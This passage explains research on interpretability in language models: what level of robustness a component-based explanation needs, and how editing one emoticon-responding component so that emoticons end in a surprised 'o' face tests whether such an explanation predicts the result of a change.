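They admit that they have no fully satisfactory rule for how robust an explanation should be. As a practical standard, they suggest that it should withstand the removals someone might realistically make while studying or editing the model, on the texts that person cares about. An explanation could then be good enough for one purpose but not another. For example, the six pieces in the princess example would help someone find where the model represents gender, but would be a poor guide to which other parts are safe to delete.

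Editing also tests an explanation more directly, because the explanation has to predict the result of a change. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one piece that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley face. They changed the vector it writes so that the model would complete every emoticon with an "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A small addition to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, achieved the change with fewer side effects. Trained on 10 examples, it did better than the manual edit near the emoticons but worse on text in general. They picked this task because the model has several pieces that respond almost only to emoticons, so most other behaviours would probably be harder to edit.
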